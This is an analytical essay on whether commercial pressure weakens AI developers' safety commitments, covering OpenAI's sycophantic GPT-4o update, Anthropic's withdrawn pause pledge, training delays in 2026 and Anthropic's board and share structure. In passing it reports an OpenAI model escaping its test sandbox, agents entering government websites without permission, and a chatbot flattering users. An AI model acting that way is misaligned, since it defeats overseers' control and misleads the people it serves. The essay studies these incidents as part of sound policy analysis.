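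OpenAI's response was quick and unusually frank. By Sunday, April 27, it could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to block future launches over problems such as deception or sycophancy, even when A/B test results look good. Until then, the tests that could block a launch had mostly covered harm by malicious users, and none measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems.

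OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. There is little sign that anyone was thinking about revenue when OpenAI overruled the testers. The testers had no veto, and their objection was vague while the figures against it were precise. But people tend to pay for products they like and use often, so the A/B test measured something close to commercial success. Staff can therefore give commercial success too much weight in a safety decision just by trusting their usual measurements.

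### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic once described its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It withdrew that commitment in February 2026. The third version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic moved the most demanding safeguards to its recommendations for the industry and wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

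Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that the old promise always had exceptions. The first version of the policy, from 2023, let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. The second let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic now starts with weaker safeguards and will adopt stronger ones only if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead.

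How much the change reduced safety depends on whether Anthropic would have kept its promise to pause. Williams and Freund already thought a pause unlikely, but they still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public promise would have damaged its reputation. They also note that Anthropic didn't lower any safeguard already in place.

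This case potentially had the largest commercial stakes of the four. To show how demanding the higher levels could be, Anthropic (2026) cited a security standard meant to stop the most capable states from stealing a model. The research institute RAND considers that standard "currently not possible" to meet. A company that had to wait until it could meet the standard might stop for years while its rivals took its customers.

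Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. It argued that if it stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It had also found its thresholds much harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that it was high either. It had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but such ambiguous results persuaded few people. Meanwhile, American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth.

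Williams and Freund report a further justification, that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. This justification also supports the critics' argument, because it implies that the people judging the danger were under more pressure to find a model safe when a finding of danger would have more serious consequences for the company. Removing these requirements should make them more honest, but it also means that a finding of danger no longer obliges the company to stop.

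Changes to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy are proposed by its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. As far as the public record shows, the board and the trust, the company's highest internal checks, agreed to the change rather than being overruled. The new policy gave them one additional power. Both must approve any report that relies heavily on a comparison with rivals' risks to justify going ahead.

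### Where Anthropic's policy loosened most

Anthropic didn't treat all the dangers covered by the policy alike. It promised to keep its existing protections against people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons, whatever its rivals do. According to its announcement, it had introduced those protections at a reasonable cost.

Anthropic loosened its commitments much more for AI that does AI research. Under the old policy, the next threshold was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. If a model reached it, the company would have had to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Anthropic replaced this threshold and a higher one with a single test of whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. The company now only recommends that developers make a strong argument for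 safety at that point. Its own promises are for projects such as better security research, close monitoring of its AI development and outside review of its risk reports.

This pattern fits the critics' argument well. Anthropic kept its promises firm where caution costs it little revenue, and loosened them where commercial and safety stakes seem most closely connected. But safeguards against the dangers of automated research are also harder to build, and nobody yet knows what would be enough, so a developer with no interest in profit might have loosened much the same promises.

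An earlier change looks more like a company adjusting a rule just before it applied. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security part of its third level of safeguards, which no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who might steal a model. Previously, the level had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic put the level into force for the first time later that month.

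Anthropic argued in the policy's list of changes that a would-be weapon maker is more likely to trick a public model into helping than to get hold of a stolen one. The argument is reasonable, but the timing makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether Anthropic changed the standard because it was wrong or because it was hard to meet. Stelling and colleagues found the same difficulty across the industry, where some companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification, though Anthropic did at least publish its reasons.

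### Would stopping alone help the careless?

Anthropic's main argument holds only under certain conditions. Suppose Anthropic and a less careful rival are equally likely to be first to build an extremely powerful model, and the chance of a catastrophe is 5% if Anthropic is first and 10% if the rival is. The overall risk is then 7.5%. If a pause cut Anthropic's risk to 3% but also cut its chance of being first to 25%, the overall risk would rise to 8.25%.

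If the rival's risk is 6% instead of 10%, the same pause lowers the overall risk from 5.5% to 5.25%. With these invented numbers, pausing alone raises the overall risk only if the rival's risk is above 7%. The argument therefore depends on Anthropic being much more careful than its competitors. Its staff have both idealistic and financial reasons to believe that it is.

The example also assumes that nobody reacts to the pause. Williams and Freund think a pause could have credibly signaled that the danger was serious and might have led others to act, though Anthropic's experience with ambiguous test results suggests that others might have ignored it. Williams and Freund add that if the real problem is that no company can stop alone, Anthropic should, by its own logic, push harder for regulation.

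Rivals may also copy the retreat, which would reverse the race to the top. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, and the faster pace gives companies a reason to loosen them further. The Future of Life Institute reported similar retreats at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, but that doesn't establish that those companies were following Anthropic.

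In November 2026, Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model, but maintained that pausing AI development entirely would be unrealistic and undesirable (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

### The MisAnthropic Statement

Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who had followed Anthropic closely believed it had broken its word. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, instead said that Anthropic had always paid too much attention to possible future catastrophes and too little to the harm that present models could do, such as through ordinary chatbot errors. In her view, the February change mattered less because the earlier policy was never very protective.

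The most prominent criticism came on November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories declare that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". They say the company warns that self-improving AI could escape human control yet races to build it first, and that it uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges". Constantin (2026) reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the center's specific charges include the February policy change and lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

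One signatory is Oliver Hart, the Nobel laureate in economics who developed the theory of amoral drift with Zingales. Others include safety researchers and people who want AI built as fast as possible. The range of signatories makes the statement newsworthy, but it is weak evidence about the dropped promise to pause. Those who want faster AI presumably don't object to Anthropic's speed, so the signatories mainly share a distrust of the company's motives and growing power.

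"Quietly" also seems an unfair description of the February change, which Anthropic announced on its website with a long explanation. The announcement was gently worded, though, and a reader could finish it understanding the new reports and goals but only vaguely aware that the company had given up its best-known promise.

### Researchers who resigned

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years of doing research there and at OpenAI. He said that both companies cared more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety (Fortune, 2026). Coxon and Anthropic agree that competition is the problem, but he thinks the company is reckless to continue, while Anthropic thinks that things would get worse if it alone stopped.

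His departure was part of a wider break between Anthropic and its former allies. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, says many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. Former employees told Nolan that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew to more than 5,000 people. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company remained true to its vision and was still trying to get AI companies to compete on safety.

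People who resign in protest are not a representative sample of employees, because those who think the company is careful mostly stay. But they know things outsiders don't, and they often give up money to speak. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the report. Anthropic now promises in its policy that no such agreement will stop its staff from raising safety concerns publicly.

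A resignation is a weak check. When nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave together in 2023, they got their way within days, but Leike's departure left the company with one fewer person arguing for safety, and it dissolved his team. The largest such exit did change the industry. Nolan reports that seven OpenAI employees left and founded Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders didn't take safety seriously enough. That also created a competitor that OpenAI now races against.

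### Investors, rivals, users and disagreement

No published account of these four decisions describes an investor asking a developer to cut testing, withhold chips, launch an update or drop a promise. Investors rarely need to ask, because executives know what growth they have promised. But the more visible pressure came from sources other than investors.

Competition is the best-supported explanation for the rushed GPT-4o tests. Anthropic itself gave "heightened competition" as a reason for its policy change, along with a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the flattery episode, OpenAI mostly wanted to please its users. The Superalignment team probably lost its chips to products and future models, although the quarrel over Altman may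 have made the team's position worse.

Honest disagreement about risk is hardest to rule out in Anthropic's case. Williams and Freund, who have no obvious reason to flatter the company, were rather negative about the change at first but became more positive as they studied it. They think it is better for a company to admit its limits than to leave in place a promise it won't keep. People can sincerely hold that view even when it is convenient for them.

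Anthropic has also given outsiders a way to test its sincerity. It promises in the policy that if it has an extremely capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. A developer worried only about careless rivals would gladly wait in that position, while one that mainly wants revenue would be tempted to sell a product nobody else can offer. But Anthropic itself decides whether the evidence of its lead is clear, so it could avoid the test by concluding that a rival is close behind.

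### Whether the larger retreats went with the larger stakes

Anthropic gave up the most far-reaching promise of the four, and it probably had the most money at stake. OpenAI also made a large retreat when it failed to give its Superalignment team the promised computing power, one of the company's scarcest resources. The shortened tests were a smaller lapse, and less was at stake. These three cases fit the pattern the critics would predict, with larger retreats where the stakes were higher.

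In the flattery episode, OpenAI overrode its testers' doubts about an update so minor that the company hadn't planned to announce it. Microsoft's unreviewed test of GPT-4 in India is a similar case. Neither fits the pattern of high commercial stakes weakening internal checks. Checks can evidently also fail because of haste, vague evidence or missing authority when little money is involved.

How easily a company corrects the failure may depend more on money. OpenAI withdrew the flattering model within days, when users could see the problem and going back cost little. But according to Fortune's sources, it never gave the Superalignment team the promised computing power. Anthropic's website lists three more revisions of its policy by the end of May 2026, but the company hasn't restored its promise to pause. Public embarrassment may also explain the difference, because hundreds of millions of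 people could notice the chatbot's flattery, while few could notice that a team lacked computing power.

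## Cases in which a developer accepted a commercial cost

Amodei says Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Such a sacrifice counts against the critics if it was large and the company had no good commercial reason to make it. The strongest candidates are three decisions Anthropic made in 2026: withholding a model with unusual hacking ability from general sale, refusing terms that the US military demanded, and delaying the training of its next model.

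### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not offer its model Claude Mythos Preview to the general public because the model was too good at hacking. It gave access to selected organisations so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software. On June 9, it began selling Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5 had safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

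The two-month gap is close to the eight weeks that the safety team asks for in the hypothetical release decision, and the commercial and safety stakes were probably both high.

Any estimate of the cost depends on a guess about how much revenue Anthropic would have added by selling Mythos to everyone. At its second-quarter rate, the company brings in about $7.7 billion in two months. If selling Mythos to everyone would have added a tenth to that, Anthropic gave up around $770 million.

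The true cost could be much lower if Anthropic was short of computing power. Suppose a chip earns $10 an hour running an older model and would earn $12 running Mythos. If every chip is already busy, keeping Mythos off the market costs the company only the $2 difference per chip each hour. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that OpenAI reached such a limit in September, when heavy use of its Astra model led it to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. Anthropic was growing even faster in the spring, so a similar shortage is plausible, though this is an inference.

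Announcing that a model is too dangerous to sell is also good publicity, and the organisations with early access were potential customers. But the danger was at least partly real. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in its ability to exploit software flaws, though the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

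A seven-month lead lowers the commercial cost of waiting and makes waiting more useful. The race models predict restraint in this position, so the case is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if a competitor were two weeks behind.

Anthropic was still a private company, so it had no daily share price to show how investors reacted, but they certainly didn't abandon it. Its valuation rose from $380 billion in February to roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first trading day in November, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Revenue growth explains most of that increase and could hide a modest loss in value caused by the company's caution.

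### The Pentagon's terms

Anthropic wanted the military's business. In June 2025, it launched a version of Claude for national security agencies, and in July it signed a two-year agreement with the Defense Department worth up to $200 million. Claude became the first frontier model that the government allowed on its classified networks. Anthropic prohibited the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons.

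In early 2026, the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused. Nolan reports that in February President Trump said he had directed every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. The department also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger military systems.

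The $200 million contract was small for Anthropic, equal to about five days' sales at its February revenue and little more than one day's by the third quarter. The designation could cost far more, because companies that work for the military may avoid a supplier with that label. If it drove away 2% of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate, the loss would be about $1.3 billion a year. Anthropic told investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" whatever the outcome of the lawsuits, and that customers might demand extra protections in their contracts.

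In August, a federal court in California found that one supply chain risk designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but in September a federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold another, made under a different law. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

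The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. That reasoning could make restraint more expensive for every developer, because a company might lose government business just for keeping the power to limit how customers use its model.

Of Anthropic's three decisions, this refusal is the hardest to explain by self-interest. Scarce computing explains little of it, and refusing earned the company little goodwill in Washington. Anthropic may have hoped to please its staff, many of whom joined because of its principles, and some civilian customers may have liked the refusal too. But Anthropic kept refusing after a powerful customer explicitly threatened it and then carried out the threat.

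It is less clear how much harm the refusal prevented. If the Pentagon can buy a comparable model without the two limits from another supplier, the refusal changes little for the people it was meant to protect. If it can't, the safety stakes might be very large, since mass surveillance could affect hundreds of millions of people.

Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause in the same month. It kept a commitment that put a small part of its revenue at risk and gave up one that might have stopped its main business for years. The critics would expect that combination. But Anthropic also had a reason unrelated to money for treating the two differently. It could honour its limits on military use even if no other company did the same, but it argued that pausing alone would leave less careful companies in the lead.

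### The measures of November 2026

On November 30, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced several more restrictions:

- Anthropic moved the start of *pretraining* for its next model, the first stage of training, from November to January. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by then.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models, as Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported. Its existing models stay on sale.
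- For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making later models more capable. It calls this an experiment.
- It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and began moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.

Anthropic wanted time to protect its model weights against theft and to improve *alignment*, which is how well a model's behavior matches what people intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. According to 爱范儿's *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026), Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It had also begun to assess major new algorithms before using them in training, checking how they affect alignment and how easily people can monitor the resulting model.

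An eight-week delay in selling a new model might cost Anthropic about $1.5 billion in sales, and a six-week delay about $850 million, by the rough estimate based on its prospectus. The loss shrinks faster than the delay because the missing growth accumulates from week to week. Even $850 million may be too high, since Anthropic could make up some of the time before the model goes on sale. The pause on releases might cost more because it has no fixed end.

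The employees who moved came mainly from the teams that Nolan lists, which work on pretraining, reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good results) and inference (running finished models). Losing 100 people from those teams matters more than losing 100 from across the company's workforce of more than 5,000.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up nearly half of it. Evaluators at METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). At that pace, Anthropic would make about as much progress in six weeks as it did in twelve weeks in 2025.

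### A delay of two or three days

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, instead estimates that the delay in pretraining postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

The group uses a mathematical model of how AI research speeds up as AI does more of it. It compares when certain capabilities arrive with and without a restriction, under many assumptions, and reports the median difference. In this model, Anthropic's six-week delay of a training run can set capabilities back by only a few days because the company's research continues during the delay. The researchers will presumably find better methods in that time, so a run that starts in January can make up much of the delay.

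Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low, and it depends on the group's forecasts of a very fast takeoff. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expected AI that could replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. They based this partly on METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic, and METR would not have been surprised by any value from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues also warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they doubted any would overturn the main conclusions.

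The 14-day wait matters more in the group's model. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the takeoff, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and AI able to do nearly all office work about four weeks later. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is modest because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

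In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) scathingly compared the offer to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He supposed that there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and extremely powerful AI, so at fourteen days each, the slowdown would total twelve weeks.

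These calculations measure how long capabilities are postponed, not how much safer they will be. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the benefit could be large even if the next model is hardly late. The estimate is awkward for Amodei, though, because if the delay sets Anthropic back by only a few days, it probably costs the company little and is weak evidence that Anthropic will make expensive sacrifices.

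### Other reasons to slow down

Anthropic had several reasons to want to show restraint publicly at the end of November. The Center for AI Safety had published *The MisAnthropic Statement* twelve days earlier, and more than 100 protesters had gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Amodei himself says responsible practices attract the best candidates, so a company losing its reputation for safety has a selfish reason to repair it.

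Another possible motive is goodwill from regulators. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, pointed out that the balance of power in Washington was about to shift and that calls for restrictions were growing. Amodei announced the delay in an essay that also proposed a federal law on frontier AI, and a chief executive who has just delayed his own company's training is a more convincing advocate for such a law.

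A natural break in Anthropic's work could also explain the timing of the pause. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asked whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and needed its computers for the later stages. Another replied that if the pause were a cover for racing ahead, someone inside would probably expose it. The risk of exposure offers some protection, but insiders would have little to expose if the pause were only partly a matter of convenience.

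In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced into a decision in ways that outsiders can't easily see.

### OpenAI slowed down first

The delay also cost Anthropic less because its main competitor, OpenAI, had recently paused some of its own frontier training. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the pause began in August, after an unreleased model escaped its *sandbox*, the sealed environment where the company tests it. The pause lasted two weeks for the models closest to release, and OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer (刘, 2026, *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*). OpenAI also estimated that its new monitoring would use about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, an expense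 that continues after a pause ends.

OpenAI was less able than Anthropic to afford a pause. 刘 relays reports that OpenAI's revenue had grown by 18% to $6.7 billion in the second quarter, while its operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, and that some shareholders were disappointed. OpenAI paused anyway, which suggests that financial weakness does not always defeat caution. But the pause followed embarrassing security incidents, so continuing would also have hurt the company. Sceptics also suggested that companies might start using safety to explain disappointing training runs, since outsiders can't easily tell which was the real reason for a pause.

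In September, OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models after its AI agents exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without permission. It then held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers had raised concerns. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and the company worried about unauthorised behaviour.

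OpenAI announced this the day before its annual conference for software developers. In 2024, it had squeezed its safety tests for GPT-4o into a week to meet a launch date just before Google's conference. The comparison suggests that resistance at OpenAI had grown as its models became more dangerous, contrary to the second part of the critics' argument. However, the company's executives were also due at the White House the next day, which would have been a terrible time for a newly released model to misbehave.

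OpenAI later said its September pause in training had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to 第一财经's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026). This helped Anthropic, which could now wait six weeks with less risk of falling behind. OpenAI paused first, which complicates the idea of a race to the top led by Anthropic. If either company copied the other, it was Anthropic, although both may just have been responding to the same alarming behaviour by their models.

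By July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. *Pacing the Frontier* says that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, which supports the critics' account of that pressure. But it also shows many employees, presumably including shareholders, openly pushing for caution. The theory of superstakeholders doesn't predict this.

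### Reading the share price

Investors seemed to like Anthropic's announcement. The shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened on November 30 and ended the day up 15.9% at $106.45. The rise suggests that investors did not expect restraint to be expensive.

An event study tries to measure how much of such a move the news caused. The researcher first estimates how the share usually moves with the market, using a period without special news, often a hundred trading days or more. This gives the expected return on the day of the news, and subtracting it from the actual return gives the *abnormal return*. If the market rose by 1% and the company's shares usually move one and a half times as much, the expected return is 1.5%, and a rise of 7% leaves an abnormal return of 5.5%.

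The researcher then compares the abnormal return with the share's usual daily movements. A 5.5% abnormal return would be a clear sign that something had happened if the share seldom moved by more than 1% a day, but it would mean very little if the share regularly jumped by 10%.

Anthropic's shares had traded on only six earlier days, which give five daily changes in closing price, too few to estimate the shares' normal movement reliably. The shares also seem to have been volatile in that period. They closed 17% above their $83 offer price on the first day. They fell below $83 the following week, according to a Reuters report cited in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), and had recovered to $91.88 by the Friday before the announcement. A 7% rise doesn't stand out much against changes of that size.

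Over the weekend, Nolan reports, rumours had also spread that Anthropic had made a major breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. The rumours had some basis, although some experts dismissed them as overblown. On December 5, *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) confirmed that the two companies had found weaknesses and told the government about them. Investors who believed the rumours on Monday morning might have bought the shares for that reason alone.

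More than half of the day's rise came after the market opened. A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that OpenAI also described a delay to its next flagship model. News that a rival is slowing down should raise Anthropic's value even if Anthropic's own delay lowers it.

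The size of the move is also suspicious. Anthropic was worth around $1.65 trillion at Friday's close, so 7% is about $115 billion, well over a hundred times the rough estimate of the sales lost through a six-week delay. Investors must have been reacting mostly to something bigger, such as the prospect of regulation, the rumoured breakthrough or a hint that the next model is extraordinarily powerful. Or the shares may have moved for no particular reason.

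Even a perfectly measured change in share price would depend on what investors had expected. Suppose they thought Anthropic would be worth 100 without any delay, but saw a 40% chance of a six-month halt that would cut its value to 80. The shares would then trade at 92. If the company announced a six-week delay that cut its value to 98, and investors stopped worrying about a longer halt, the shares would rise by about 6.5% even though the delay had cost the owners money.

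### Microsoft's shares in 2023

Microsoft's shares had traded for decades when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, so their normal behaviour was easy to estimate. They fell about 1.7% that Friday, although OpenAI announced the dismissal only about half an hour before the market closed. On Monday, after Nadella offered to hire Altman and his team, they rose about 2% to a record close, while the broad American market rose by less than 1%. By Wednesday, with Altman reinstated, they were back within 1% of their price before the dismissal.

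Both moves were in the direction one would expect if investors disliked the dismissal and liked Microsoft's response. Microsoft was worth about $2.8 trillion, so Friday's fall erased nearly $50 billion of its market value, more than three times what the company had invested in OpenAI. But Microsoft's shares often moved 1% or 2% that year without dramatic news, so it would be hard to distinguish either move from chance, even with a careful event study.

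Microsoft was so large that even a crisis at OpenAI barely affected its share price. Anthropic's shares should respond strongly to news about its models, but in November 2026 they had almost no trading history for comparison. If Anthropic announces another delay after a year of trading, on a day without other important news, the change in its share price will be much better evidence.

OpenAI's board removed a popular chief executive without explaining why, whereas Anthropic's chief executive announced the restraint himself and gave reasons and a likely end date. Investors may be much more worried by a fight over who runs a company than by a planned delay.

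### The chief executive was on the side of caution

Amodei publicly defended each of Anthropic's decisions, and nobody has reported that a director, trustee or safety team forced executives into any of them. The three cases therefore show that a chief executive can choose restraint under commercial pressure, but not that anyone at Anthropic could stop a chief executive who wanted to go ahead, which the critics doubt.

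OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is closer to such a test, because its researchers objected and the company held the model back. But Altman had been discussing a slowdown with staff for weeks and had called for one publicly, so the researchers may have faced little resistance.

Relative to its sales, the costs Anthropic accepted also didn't clearly grow with the danger, though they rose in dollars as the company grew. The military contract was worth less than 2% of a year's sales when the company refused the terms. The November delay, at $850 million, would cost a little over 1% of a year's sales at the third-quarter rate. The estimate for Mythos is similar, at about 2%, but it depends on a guess.

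### Cases that nobody sees

The public record can greatly overstate how often a developer chooses safety over money, because companies tend to publicise those choices and keep quiet about the others. Suppose a developer faces 100 decisions in which safety and money conflict, and chooses safety in 20. If it publicises 15 of those 20, and only 10 of the other 80 are leaked, outsiders will see 25 cases and conclude that it chose safety 60% of the time.

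The public record can also be biased the other way, by omitting cases in which a developer accepted a cost. A company might hold a model for three weeks while its safety team finishes testing, and never mention the delay because customers didn't know the launch date. Journalists have less reason to investigate a delay that nobody noticed than a complaint from someone who resigned. Nobody knows which bias is stronger.

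Most of the well-documented cases of restraint also come from Anthropic, and its conduct may be weak evidence of how Meta or xAI would act. Even at Anthropic, any of several changes that happened together during 2026 could explain the November measures. The company became much richer, its models became more dangerous, its critics became louder, and its rival had to slow down.

Nobody can observe what would have happened without these decisions. Anthropic might have limited Mythos to a few customers for two months anyway, because it lacked the computers to serve more. The Pentagon might never have used Claude for mass surveillance even with permission. The pretraining run might have been delayed until January for technical reasons.

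Outside evaluators could fill some of these gaps. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with evaluators who have roughly the same access as an employee. If they recorded every time safety staff asked for a delay, how much money was at stake and what the company then did, outsiders could count the refusals and compromises that the news never reports.

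## Whether charters, share classes and laws can shield safety decisions

Dario Amodei favored caution in all three of Anthropic's costly decisions of 2026, so they don't show whether anyone else at the company could hold back a model he wanted to release. Anthropic's governing documents partly answer this question. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that investors ask whether the authority to pause a release would remain in place after a missed revenue target.

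Suppose Anthropic has finished a model, and withholding it for six months on safety grounds would reduce the company's value by 3%, or about $50 billion. Who could block or reverse the decision to withhold it depends mostly on who made that decision.

### If Anthropic's founders want to wait

Other shareholders could do very little to stop Anthropic's seven co-founders from holding back a model. The public can buy only Class A shares, which have one vote each. The co-founders jointly own a company that holds the single Class F share, which carries no right to profits but has 50.1% of the votes on almost everything shareholders decide. Class A shares together can never have more than 49.9% of those votes, however many Anthropic issues (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Business partners such as Amazon and Google mostly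 hold Class N shares, which have no votes except where the law requires them.

Angry investors therefore can't vote out the founders' directors, and a bidder can't buy control on the stock market as in Hart and Zingales's example. A lawsuit would also be hard to win, because Delaware courts don't second-guess a business decision that directors made with care and without a conflict of interest. A public benefit corporation's directors can also point to their duty to weigh the public's interests, and they have more freedom to refuse a high bid than Twitter's directors had in 2022. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that Twitter's directors could hardly have refused Elon Musk's offer, even if they had thought him the wrong owner, because it was so much more than their advisers thought the company was worth.

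This protection weakens if most of the co-founders can't agree on how to vote the Class F share, because its votes then follow the split among the Class A votes. Suppose three founders want to keep a director who backed the delay, three want that director gone, and the seventh abstains. If Class A shareholders vote 70 to 30 against the director, the Class F votes divide the same way and the director loses the seat. Investors thus gain real power when the founders disagree, as they might well do about a decision that costs $50 billion. The Class F share also disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the holding company for 90 days.

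### If the founders want to release

Now suppose that the founders want to sell the model and the Long-Term Benefit Trust wants to wait. The trust votes through the single Class T share, which has no expiry date and no right to profits. The Associated Press describes how Anthropic fills the seven seats on its board:

- The trust elects three directors.
- The other shareholders elect three, so the founders' 50.1% normally decides.
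- The trust nominates the seventh, but can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control.

Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) overstates the power of Anthropic's trust when it reports that the trust picks four of the seven directors and can stop the company's decisions. The trust controls only three seats on its own, and the seventh director must be acceptable to both the trust and the founders. If that director sides with the founders, the board can vote 4–3 to release a model, and replacing the trust's own three directors would not change the result. If the director sides with the trust, the founders lose the vote and don't appear to have a way to remove the director on their own. A director whom both sides accept might be a fair judge, or might just dislike conflict.

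The trust seems to have been stronger before Anthropic went public. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, found that the earlier charter let the trust elect four directors and did not mention a committee's consent. An unpublished voting agreement may already have limited the trust's choice of directors. If it didn't, Anthropic weakened its main check on the founders just as its share price began to show how much each delay cost, as the critics would predict.

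The trust had not fully used its earlier power. One of its four board seats fell vacant in May 2026 and was still empty in early October. The charter let the chief executive, Amodei, break ties, so he would have decided if the three directors the trust had chosen had opposed a release and the other three had supported it.

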